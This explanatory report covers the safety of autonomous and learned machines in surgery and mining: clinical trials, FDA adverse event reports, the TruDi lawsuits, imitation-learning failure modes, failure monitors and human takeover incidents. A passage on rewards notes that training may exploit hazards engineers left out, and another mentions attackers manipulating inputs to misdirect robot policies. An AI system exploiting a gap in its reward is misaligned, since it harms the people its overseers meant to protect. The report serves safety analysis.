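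The clearer difference was in side effects. Within three months, 26% of the waterjet group and 42% of the standard group had a complication that met the trial's safety definition. Among sexually active men, 10% lost the ability to ejaculate after the waterjet and 36% after the standard operation. The surgeon can draw the outline to spare the tissue needed for ejaculation, and the machine follows it. The main drawback is bleeding. Water doesn't seal blood vessels as electric current does, so the surgeon has to control the bleeding afterwards.

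These trials show that a machine moving by itself inside a patient can be about as safe as a surgeon operating by hand, or safer, when the plan covers everything that matters. The machines in these trials carried out plans that a person had checked, whereas a learned policy, such as the one that removed the rabbits' appendixes, has no such plan to check.

### Little evidence on the learned parts

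Some surgical robots on the market contain machine learning, but trials rarely test it separately. In *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Coste, Barbot and Chevalier examined ten surgical robots sold in Europe or the United States that met their definition of a collaborative AI system. The ten included the da Vinci Xi and Mako, a robot for joint replacement. Very few studies had tested the performance or safety of the learned components, and most of those were preclinical or involved a handful of patients. Only six of the 30 studies they analysed took place at more than one hospital. Seven of the ten manufacturers did not explicitly mention using AI.

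This makes even good trial results hard to interpret. If patients do better with a robot that contains a learned feature, the feature may have helped, done nothing or done slight harm that the robot's other advantages outweighed. To find out, researchers would have to randomise patients to the same robot with the feature switched on or off.

### Fourteen years of reports to the FDA

Trials of a few hundred patients can miss rare accidents, so researchers also look at adverse event reports. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and patients and doctors can report them voluntarily. Each report means that someone suspected a device was involved.

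For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues wrote software to extract every adverse event report about robotic keyhole surgery from 2000 to 2013, and checked its output by hand. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons did about 1.75 million robotic operations over that period, or roughly 165 for every report. Surgeons steered nearly all of these robots, and the malfunctions were mostly in electrical and mechanical equipment.

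| Malfunction | Reports | Classed as injury | Classed as death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moving unintentionally or not responding | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Loss or blurring of the video | 275 | 18 | 0 |

The categories overlap because one report can describe several malfunctions. Burns from stray current caused the most injuries in the table, but system errors disrupted operations more often. A system error means the robot has detected a fault and stopped, either permanently or until somebody restarts it. In 62% of those reports, the surgical team finished the operation without the robot. The safety mechanism had worked as intended, but the patient still needed a surgeon who could continue by other means.

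The number of reports per year rose about 32-fold after 2006, while the number of operations rose tenfold. Most of the growth was in malfunction reports, but reports of injury and death stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards. Alemzadeh and colleagues connect the jump in reports after mid-2012 with a change in how the manufacturer reported broken instruments, and with press coverage and FDA statements in early 2013.

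Reported deaths were about nine times as frequent in chest, heart, head and neck surgery (52.2 per 100,000 operations) as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery (5.7 per 100,000). Much of the difference is presumably because the operations are riskier. Of the 86 death reports that the researchers read closely, half attributed the death to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by the surgical team, while nearly a third gave no usable cause. Equipment malfunctions were much more common in injury reports, occurring in 62% of 410.

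The true numbers are almost certainly higher. Hospitals that had published their own records found malfunctions in about 3% of robotic operations on average, more than six times the rate in the FDA reports. FDA reports of complications amounted to 0.08% of operations, while the lowest complication rate in earlier studies was 2%. Many complications are unrelated to the robot and so are never reported to the FDA.

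### Newer counts

Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, repeated the analysis for January 2015 to June 2025. They found 66,651 reports, or 420 per 100,000 operations, including 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000. The combined rate of injuries and deaths, about 58 per 100,000, is some 30% below the earlier figure.

The difference between the two rates doesn't show that robotic surgery became 30% safer, because the studies counted different sets of operations. Hsieh and Huang divided by 15.9 million operations, apparently a worldwide total, while Alemzadeh and colleagues divided by American operations only. The FDA is unlikely to hear of accidents abroad as reliably as those in the United States, so a worldwide denominator makes the rate look lower.

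They also found that injury reports per operation were about 30 times as frequent for the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, as for the X and Xi models. A difference that large deserves investigation, but it may partly reflect surgeons using the SP for different operations or the manufacturer reporting more fully on its newer product.

The typical reported failure of orthopaedic robots varies with the robot's task. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 521 FDA reports from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failure during the operation was the most common problem, accounting for 56% of events. In spine surgery, where robots help surgeons place screws close to nerves, imprecision accounted for 66% of the reported complications for two systems, according to *Spine robots' hidden costs* (Becker's Spine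 Review). Surgeons abandoned the robot in about a third of cases, and the average delay was 58 minutes. Imprecision can be more dangerous than a breakdown because the surgeon may not notice it.

*Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* lists 140 reports on joint-replacement robots from 2012 to 2025, 48 of them in 2025. Manufacturers and suppliers submitted all but three. Usable counts of operations exist for only two financial years in that period, so nobody can tell whether the robots became less reliable or just more common.

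Studies that count failures in a known series of operations avoid this problem. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci* covers one such study, in which the Hugo robot had technical failures in 14% of operations and the da Vinci in 0.5%. None of the studies reported that Hugo's malfunctions had harmed a patient. Medtronic, which makes Hugo, issued a software update in 2024 that addressed many of the malfunctions.

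### The TruDi navigation system

The best-known allegations of harm from machine learning in surgery concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. Unlike a surgical robot, it doesn't move. It is used in operations on the sinuses, the air-filled spaces behind the nose and forehead. These lie close to the brain and the carotid arteries that supply it with blood, so an error of a few millimetres can be catastrophic.

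In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on the market for about three years. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that the agency had since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. The FDA had not confirmed any of the reports.

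Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one case, fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from a patient's nose. In another, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued in Texas.

Erin Ralph had a sinus operation in Fort Worth on 23 June 2022, according to court records cited by the AI Incident Database (2026). The surgeon was inflating a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, and that a clot then caused a stroke. Surgeons later removed part of Ralph's skull to make room for the swelling brain. In May 2023, the same surgeon operated on Donna Fernihough, whose suit alleges that a carotid artery burst during the operation. Fernihough had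 a stroke the same day.

Fernihough's suit further alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, rushed it out, and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. It also alleges that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems. Acclarent paid the surgeon, who was a consultant to the company, more than $550,000 up to 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. Reuters could not verify the suits' allegations, and a court order keeps some supporting documents from the public.

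Acclarent denies the claims in both cases, which were still in progress in February 2026. It argues that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any alleged injury. Integra says the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi when something went wrong.

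### Why the TruDi count settles so little

Reports involving TruDi rose from eight in three years to at least 100 in about four years, or from fewer than three a year to roughly 25, about a ninefold increase. Without the number of operations before and after 2021, we cannot tell whether the rate of reports per operation also rose. That rate would have stayed about the same if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, but more than quadrupled if they used it only twice as often.

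Reporting habits may also have changed. Reports about the da Vinci robot rose steeply after the manufacturer changed its reporting practice and the robot received a burst of publicity. A widely advertised AI feature could likewise make staff quicker to suspect the device. The number of reports also differs from the number of incidents, because the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident and many incidents are never reported to it.

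Even a confirmed rise in the rate would not identify the cause. Leaks of brain fluid and injuries to the carotid artery are known risks of sinus surgery and occurred long before anyone used AI. The software may also have changed in other ways when Acclarent added the learned component. Acclarent said that component identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks, but most of the alleged errors concern the displayed position of the instrument. A navigation system can get that position wrong without any fault in a learned model, because its tracking fails or because somebody has aligned the patient's head badly with the scan.

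The reports about TruDi are consistent with either a harmless change or a dangerous one, and Integra's statement that there is no credible evidence of a link does not show that the system is safe. Investigators could learn much more by comparing the device's logs with scans that show where the instrument actually was, if the logs record what the screen showed and which software version was running.

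Reuters also looked beyond TruDi and found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. Only 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may describe a broken cable, an unrelated complication or an algorithm error that nobody recognised.

Recalls can be counted without knowing how many operations were performed. Reuters reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Most AI devices reach the American market without being tested on patients, so some faults may appear only once hospitals start using them.

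## Why do adaptive machines fail when conditions change?

Most of what is known about how learned policies fail comes from robots in laboratories, where researchers can change one condition at a time and count the failures. The causes described below often occur together, but they need different remedies.

### Unfamiliar scenes

Training fits a policy to everything in its images, including details irrelevant to the task. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught a small robot arm to find and grasp the loose thread after each stitch, one of a surgical assistant's tasks. All 160 demonstrations used a silicone skin pad surrounded by a blue surgical drape. The team then removed the drape, which exposed a cluttered tabletop to the cameras, and ran four policies 20 times each.

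| Policy | Training | Success with the drape | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | These demonstrations only | 50% | 10% |
| Diffusion Policy | These demonstrations only | 65% | 10% |
| SmolVLA | Pretrained, then these demonstrations | 65% | 40% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | Pretrained, then these demonstrations | 75% | 50% |

Without the drape, but with the same thread and pad, Diffusion Policy made no coherent attempt in 18 of its 20 runs. ACT usually still reached for the thread but misjudged the distance, which suggests that it had been using the background to judge depth. The two pretrained policies each succeeded only five fewer times, a drop that chance alone could explain.

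The best-known remedy is variety in the training data. Randomised training conditions raised the success rate of Kadokawa and colleagues' excavator from under 20% to over 90%. Variety is harder to get in surgery. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that surgical datasets typically hold a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations. They first trained a model to predict how surgical video continues, which needs no record of the robot's movements, and then trained it on the scarce demonstrations. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 63.5% to 77.8%. These tests show that a model can learn more from few demonstrations, but they did not measure robustness because the conditions stayed the same.

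Newer general-purpose models may be much less brittle. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 99.6% of selected tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies conditions such as lighting and camera position. The model needed well-written instructions but no further training. Moving household objects in a simulator is very different from handling bleeding tissue, but the result is a reason to doubt that learning robots will always fail under changed conditions as ACT and Diffusion Policy did.

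### Hidden objects and failing sensors

A policy can also fail in familiar surroundings because its sensors miss information it needs. The excavator's own bucket hid rocks from its sensors, and driverless trucks could not detect a slippery road until they slid on it. In surgery, Sun and colleagues regard the endoscope's narrow, often blocked view as the most critical limit on the models they tested.

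Wang and colleagues tested how much each camera contributes by training versions of their policies with only one. Without the side camera, the arm misjudged depth in 40% to 65% of attempts. Without the camera on the arm, it missed to the left or right in 30% to 45%. The best policy's success rate fell from 75% with both cameras to 45% with the arm camera alone and 15% with the side camera alone. A policy that trained with two cameras and lost one mid-task would probably do no better, since these versions had at least trained with a single view.

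Adding a sensor with different blind spots helps, as does moving whatever blocks the view. *SurgeCount* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges by moving them one at a time from a tangled pile into numbered slots. It tries to grasp each sponge by a blue thread. When other sponges cover the thread, the left arm lifts an edge to expose it, which worked in 78% of attempts. Uncovering the thread solved only part of the problem, because the right arm then grasped it in only 33% of attempts, compared with 54% for threads that were visible from the start.

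### Small errors that add up

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell worked out how badly small errors can accumulate in imitation learning. Suppose a task takes *T* decisions, each wrong decision or bad situation costs at most 1, and the policy differs from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. Then the policy's expected total cost *J*(π) satisfies

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

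where *J*(π\*) is the expert's own cost. The square appears because an error can happen at any of the *T* decisions and can spoil all the decisions that remain. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* spells this out: the 2020 paper gives the chance that the first error comes at decision *t* as ε(1 − ε)<sup>*t*−1</sup>, after which a policy that is completely lost pays for *T* − *t* + 1 decisions. While errors are rare, the sum is about *T*²ε/2, so a task twice as long costs about four times as much.

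This worst case can happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple program to steer a kart in a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. Training it on more laps of expert driving did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

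Their remedy, called DAgger, trains the policy on its own mistakes. The policy drives, an expert supplies the correct steering for each situation the policy gets into, and the next policy trains on all the data so far. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off. With this kind of training the bound becomes

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε

where ε is now the error rate in situations that the policy itself creates, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert can put things right within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If the damage is permanent, *u* can be as large as *T*, which brings back the square. A bucket in the wrong place has a small *u*. A cut through the wrong duct has a large one, and no amount of training on mistakes changes that. *Toward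 the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves the general point: without extra assumptions, no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth, even one that can consult the expert as it learns.

Later theoretical results are mixed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that measuring training error differently can remove the dependence on task length in some settings. But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, explain that such results require a precision that a program can achieve when it picks from a list of options but not when it outputs continuous movements, as a robot arm does. For continuous movements, they construct stable, well-behaved systems in which a simple policy's error grows exponentially with task length. Policies that plan several movements at once, or that are trained on sufficiently varied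 demonstrations, can avoid this growth.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot makes five decisions a second, as the kart did, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing an unrecoverable error. A 34-second task, about as long as the slowest of the rabbit appendectomies, takes 170 decisions. The chance of completing it without such an error is 0.999<sup>170</sup>, or about 84%. A 30-minute task takes 9,000 decisions, and the chance falls to 0.999<sup>9,000</sup>, or about 1 in 8,000. To succeed 99% of the time over 30 minutes, the robot could make an unrecoverable error only about once in 900,000 decisions.

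Now suppose that errors are just as frequent, but the robot or a person corrects some of them before they do harm.

| Share of errors corrected | Success over 34 seconds | Success over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 98% | 41% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 99.98% | 99% |

For a long task, the ability to recover from errors can matter more than a modest improvement in accuracy. Halving the error rate without recovery would raise the 30-minute figure to only about 1%.

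The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every decision. Real errors cluster, because consecutive camera images are nearly the same and some patients or sites are harder than others. If all the errors occurred in one operation out of ten, at a rate of 1% per decision, the average would still be 0.1%, but 90% of the 30-minute operations would succeed. Almost all the failures would then involve the same kind of patient, which an average success rate would not show.

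### What recovery is worth in practice

The sponge-counting robot shows that recovering from failures can partly make up for an unreliable skill. Even for visible threads, three first-attempt grasps in a row would succeed only about 15% of the time. But the robot stopped after each step, and a general-purpose vision-language model checked the camera images and chose what to do next, including another attempt. The robot averaged 4.3 retries per trial and counted all three sponges correctly in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 for the best of four policies that ran without such checks. Kim and colleagues changed several things at once, so the gain isn't due to retries alone. It also depended on failed grasps being harmless, since a sponge that slips stays in the tray.

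Developers can combine training on mistakes with recovery during use. In *Recova* (2026), a study of tasks such as stacking rings and packing a pencil box, DAgger training raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. A human partner can also help a robot recover. The best of Wang and colleagues' policies handled 23 of 25 stitches when working with a surgeon on a practice pad, partly because the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as one would for a human assistant.

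Training on mistakes does not fix every failure that looks like an accumulated error. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, found that accumulated errors mattered a lot in a simulated furniture-assembly task when the policy had 100 demonstrations, but much less when it had 200 or more. With the larger datasets, a short memory caused more trouble. Many policies receive only the last one or two camera images, so a policy imitating a person who paused before inserting a table leg can't tell how long it has already paused. The robot hovered or repeatedly lined up the leg until time ran out. Three rounds of training on mistakes did not remove these loops, because the human-like corrections contained the same pauses. A longer memory helped more. The phase predictor in the rabbit study failed at a related task, tracking the operation's progress.

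### Learning the wrong cue

Training rewards any pattern that predicts the expert's action, even if it is not the reason for the action. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out vertically if another book was stacked on top and horizontally otherwise. In the demonstrations, a white background happened to coincide with the horizontal pull. When the background was white in the tests, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book stacked on top, and the stacked book fell. It succeeded in 44% of attempts.

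Looking only at failures can lead to the wrong diagnosis. A stacked book was present whenever a book fell, and one method that compared failed with successful attempts identified the stacked book as the cause. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how the policy's success would change if each demonstration counted for slightly more or less in training. This identified the horizontal pulls against a white background as the harmful demonstrations, and rebalancing the demonstrations raised success to 84%.

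A cue can also be a consequence of the action it seems to predict. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a driving policy that can see the brake light on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the expert is braking, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on, and drives worse than a policy that can't see it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes this explanation and attributes such failures to feedback. Once the car brakes, its own braking creates situations that the training data represents badly, and it keeps braking. The first explanation implies that engineers should find and remove the false cue, while the second implies that they should measure and correct for the mismatch between the training data and the situations the policy creates. Either way, a policy can match recorded driving almost perfectly and still drive badly, just as the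 rabbit study's most accurate policies on recorded data were among the most dangerous.

### A reward that omits a hazard

Reinforcement learning does not teach a policy to avoid a hazard that its reward leaves out. The boulder policy's reward left out bystanders, so the policy's success rate does not indicate whether it would avoid people.

The best measured example of the resulting harm comes from ROBODOC, which did not learn but followed a plan that ignored the muscle beside the bone. A learned policy can make such an omission worse, because training searches for ways to raise the policy's score and may find one that exploits something the engineers forgot.

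Engineers can add a penalty for a hazard that the reward leaves out, but the policy may still risk the hazard if the expected gain is large enough. Suppose hitting a person loses 1,000 points and a shortcut gains 0.05, which is within the range of the boulder policy's smaller rewards. The policy would still gain on average by taking the shortcut whenever the chance of hitting someone was below one in 20,000. An excavator that took the shortcut 500 times a day at just under that risk could expect to hit somebody about every 40 days. For this reason, engineers usually want a hard limit outside the reward to handle the most serious hazards. Imitation learning doesn't require a written reward, which Guo and colleagues count as an advantage for delicate contact, where a reward is hardest to specify. But its training also leaves out any hazard that never came up in the demonstrations.

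### Confident and wrong

An ordinary policy's output doesn't indicate when an image is unfamiliar, so one common safeguard is to train several policies and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard on four tasks, two in simulation and two on a da Vinci research robot. They compared it with a monitor that learns from successful runs how the scene should change after each series of commands and raises an alarm when the camera shows something else.

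| Failure | Caught by disagreement among three policies | Caught by the monitor, using the wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Robot drops the needle | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Needle slips in the grip | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Simulated blood on the images, needle task | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Simulated blood on the images, ring task | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Camera image freezes | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All 320 failures | 32% | 96% |

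Both methods raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Checking for disagreement between the policies probably missed so much because they had learned from the same demonstrations and tended to make the same mistake. A frozen image also shows them all the same plausible but outdated scene. Huang and colleagues point out that a simple dedicated check may be enough to detect that fault.

The monitor caught only 46% of failures when it used a fixed camera further away. On average, its alarm came about a second after the failure began, enough time for the real robot to receive ten more commands. The team set the alarm threshold from 19 successful runs per task. The stated limit on false alarms holds only while later successful runs resemble those 19, so a change in conditions can disrupt both the alarm and the policy. All of these tests used artificial tissue.

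People can also cause such failures on purpose by manipulating inputs to misdirect a robot's learned policy. Tests with accidental disturbances may badly understate this risk, because an attacker can look for the input that does the most damage.

### Machines that keep learning

Online learning, in which a robot updates its parameters while it works, could correct some of these failures where they happen. No heavy machine or surgical robot in commercial service is known to do this, although companies publish too little to rule it out. The haul truck that may learn from each trip is a possible exception. Guo and colleagues write that robots are normally retrained off site, and they propose an alternative.

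In one system, a large model stays frozen while a small module adds a correction to each of its movements. Whenever an operator takes over, the module trains on the difference between what the operator did and what the large model would have done. In a test where a real robot plugged a connector into a socket, two hours of human data raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%, though the robot still failed nearly half the time.

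Freezing the large model limits forgetting, because a neural network keeps many skills in the same parameters and an update that improves one can damage another. An excavator that adapted to clay for a month might dig sand worse than before, and nobody would notice until it returned to sand. Zhai and colleagues saw their older digging policy get worse at its original task after it adapted to new conditions.

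Feedback from the machine's own actions is harder to avoid. A truck that learned to avoid a certain junction would collect no more data there, and so could not discover that the junction had become safe. Guo and colleagues found a subtler version in their own design. The machine's movement is *a* = *a*<sub>b</sub> + Δ, where *a*<sub>b</sub> comes from the large model and Δ is a correction from a small module. The training target for Δ is *a*<sub>h</sub> − *a*<sub>b</sub>, where *a*<sub>h</sub> is the operator's movement. If the module receives *a*<sub>b</sub> as an input, it can subtract *a*<sub>b</sub>, which cancels the large model's contribution. The module then has to learn the whole movement from a handful of takeovers. The team therefore withheld *a*<sub>b</sub> from the module.

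The third drawback is that every update makes earlier test results less reliable. Some earlier designs cap the size of the correction, which keeps those results partly useful. With a two-millimetre cap, for example, the tool's target is never more than two millimetres from where the tested model would have placed it in the same situation. But each correction changes the next situation, so over a whole task the tool can still move more than two millimetres from the tested path.

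Freezing the parameters does not always avoid this problem. For models that outsiders cannot retrain, Guo and colleagues add the operator's corrections to the text and images that the model receives with each request. The machine then acts differently after each correction, even though its parameters never change. Anyone who relies on old test results would also have to freeze the stored corrections, or test again whenever one is added.

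### Fixed programs fail too

Fixed programs also fail when conditions change. ROBODOC did not learn, and the haul trucks that slid in the rain mostly did not either. Both followed rules whose assumptions had stopped being true. Preset digging paths fail for the same reason in unexpectedly hard soil.

Adaptation can also prevent accidents. A truck that detected a wet road and slowed down before it lost grip would have avoided the kind of collision that happened at Jimblebar. Refusing to update a model is risky too, because a known fault recurs in every machine that runs it until somebody installs a new version.

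One advantage of fixed programs is that engineers can read their assumptions. An engineer who sees a rule that sets a speed for dry roads may ask about wet ones. Nobody could have found the book-pulling policy's assumption of a white background by reading its parameters. But being able to read the assumptions helps less if nobody checks them against the site, as with the unmarked turning loop at Jimblebar.

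There is therefore a stronger case for letting a machine adjust to what it senses than for letting it keep learning unsupervised. A machine whose policy is fixed can still slow down on a wet road or change its grip in hard soil, and engineers can test it in those conditions beforehand. Updating the policy during work helps most where sites differ in ways that nobody can anticipate, and where a bad update leads only to a spoiled scoop or a missed socket. A surgical team could record the corrections made during an operation, then retrain the model and test the new version before using it on the next patient.

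## What happens when the machine must stop or hand back control?

When a machine detects a fault or a situation it can't handle, it can go into a safe state, hand control to a person, or do both. Mines rely mostly on the safe state. For example, a driverless truck stops if it loses its network connection. Surgical robots depend much more on a person taking over, because somebody has to finish the operation.

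### When stopping is safe

A moving haul truck is dangerous mainly because of its kinetic energy, which stopping removes. Once its brakes hold, the truck can usually wait for hours, and the mine loses only production. During surgery, however, the patient's condition keeps changing while the robot is stopped.

Suppose a fault occurs while a robot is holding a bleeding artery shut with a gripper. Opening the jaws would restart the bleeding. Keeping them shut would control it for the moment, but the surgeon would have to clamp the artery another way before anyone could remove the robot. If the fault had come a second earlier, with the jaws still open, freezing would have left the artery bleeding. The right response depends on what the instruments are doing when the fault occurs, so a robot that can't reliably tell which phase of the operation it is in, like the one in the rabbit study, can't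 be trusted to choose it.

Stopping can also be dangerous for a truck, because if it halts just past a blind bend, the next driver may see it too late. In October 2018, a driverless truck stopped on a ramp at a mine in Western Australia, and staff set up a single lane for other trucks to pass it. A worker arrived, started the truck and drove it up the ramp into the path of a passing truck. Every component had worked as intended, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues explain that the restarted truck took a while to begin broadcasting its position, and the driver had no indication of this in the cab.

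Some surgical robots can stop quite safely. One that is touching nothing can freeze or withdraw, and an arm that halted before reaching a rabbit's appendix did no harm. A robot that mills bone can usually lift its tool clear, and when ROBODOC failed in 13 hip operations, surgeons finished them by hand. But an instrument that withdraws while gripping bowel may tear it.

### How long a takeover takes

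To take over, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance of Highly Automated Vehicles*, a 2023 study of remote operators, describes the mental part using a 1995 model by the engineer Mica Endsley. The operator first perceives what is relevant, then understands how it fits together, then predicts what will happen next, and each stage depends on the one before. Distance delays both the picture sent to the operator and the command sent back to the vehicle.

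The loaded truck in the 2019 Jimblebar collision was travelling at 27 km/h, or 7.5 metres per second. If a supervisor needed two seconds to go through all four steps, a truck at that speed would cover 15 metres before braking started. Assuming it then slowed by 2 metres per second every second, it would need another 14 metres to stop, or another 28 on a wet road with half the grip.

Suppose that software limits a surgical instrument to 50 millimetres per second. If the surgeon takes one second to react, the instrument could travel up to 50 millimetres in that time. Instruments usually move more slowly than their limit, but even at a tenth of that speed it would travel 5 millimetres, which could be catastrophic beside a carotid artery. Waiting for an alarm adds to the delay. The monitor that detected slipping needles in the laboratory raised its alarm about a second after the failure began,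 and the surgeon would start to react only then. The first protection near delicate tissue therefore has to be an automatic limit.

Most measurements of takeover time come from road cars. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* puts the average reaction time to a takeover request at about 2.7 seconds. The two real cars it tested alerted the driver only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane.

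Drivers who take back control quickly don't necessarily do so safely, because they can grab the wheel long before they know where to steer. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. Another study it cites found that drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds' notice.

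People can also be wrong about whether they took over. In *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, a display that turned red cut reaction times by an average of 0.42 seconds, but the automation still had to intervene in most takeovers. Most participants thought they had handled the situation themselves.

These figures don't apply directly to mines or hospitals. A driver sits in the one vehicle that needs help and faces the road. A mine controller may first have to work out which of 25 trucks needs help, while a surgeon may have to reach for another instrument.

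### Two stopped trucks that drove off

On 29 December 2019, two workers at an open-pit mine in Western Australia were about to board two stationary driverless trucks when the trucks drove forward. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) explains how this happened.

A trailer that provided wireless coverage for part of the mine had failed. The two trucks stopped, apparently because they had lost their connection, and the mine sent the workers to recover them by hand. Staff also began deactivating other vehicles in the area because they believed none of the driverless trucks there could resume work.

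The two trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, not because they had lost their own. The control system had put a virtual "safety bubble" around those vehicles to keep trucks away. When staff deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles, its bubble disappeared, so the two trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and moved off. One worker got into the cab of one truck and took control. The other stepped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

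From the ground, a truck that has lost its connection looks much like one waiting for an obstruction to clear. The workers could not see the bubble or know that deactivating a vehicle somewhere else would release the trucks. But the trucks' indicator lights did show that they were in "exception" mode, a temporary stop, and not in "suspended" mode, in which people may approach. WorkSafe WA found that the workers had not observed the lights, and that earlier network trouble may have made them less alert to the danger. Even a worker who had read the lights correctly would not have known when the stop would end.

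The trucks also failed to detect people about to board. The regulator told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make sure people in the field can recognise them. It also asked mines to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, so that nobody has to walk up to one.

A stationary machine is therefore safe for someone on foot only if it will stay stationary until a person deliberately releases it. The trucks that reversed at Christmas Creek and Goonyella after their connections returned had the same weakness. Requiring a person to approve every restart would remove it but could slow work considerably. Rollers running Bluelight's software have made more than 60,000 automatic safety stops while compacting over a billion square feet, or roughly one stop for every 1,500 square metres, according to Equipment World's *Bluelight Expands Retrofit Autonomy to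 Volvo Articulated Trucks, Cat Rollers*. A sensible compromise might be to let machines restart by themselves after brief stops for passing traffic, but never after a network fault or once somebody has set out to recover them.

Confusion about modes can also leave a machine with nobody driving it. In June 2014, a worker was riding in a driverless truck to calibrate it and accidentally switched it to manual mode. Fifteen seconds later, the truck drove up an earth bank beside the road.

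### One person, several machines

Noticing a problem is harder for someone who supervises several machines. On 27 May 2019, a trainee at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a control trailer, where an experienced operator was instructing the trainee. One bulldozer stopped pushing, and while the trainee looked for the fault, another reversed into a 120-tonne excavator with a person in the cab.

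NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes several failures that coincided. The excavator's operator thought all the dozers had moved to another part of the site. The excavator did not appear on the map used by the trainee operating the dozers, because it lacked their positioning system and a broken sensor had disabled the one it did have. The trainee's main screen showed four camera views from the selected dozer, with two small views from each of the other dozers in a side panel.

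The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways, then kept hitting it while trying to reach its programmed position. About 14 seconds after the first contact, the dozer detected that its tracks were slipping and stopped. The excavator's operator called for help by radio but could not get through until the dozer had stopped. The NSW Resources Regulator noted that the operator had no other way to stop the dozer from the excavator. The operator was uninjured.

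The trainee was working on another machine and didn't notice. Slow reactions were not the problem, because fourteen seconds is about five times the average takeover time for a car driver. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues call the trainee's failure to notice entirely understandable, because people are very poor at watching for rare events. The mine's remedies relied less on watching. Mining Monthly reports that the mine fitted excavators with a system that sounds an alarm when a dozer comes close and stops the dozer if it gets closer. The mine also gave excavator operators a control that stops all the dozers.

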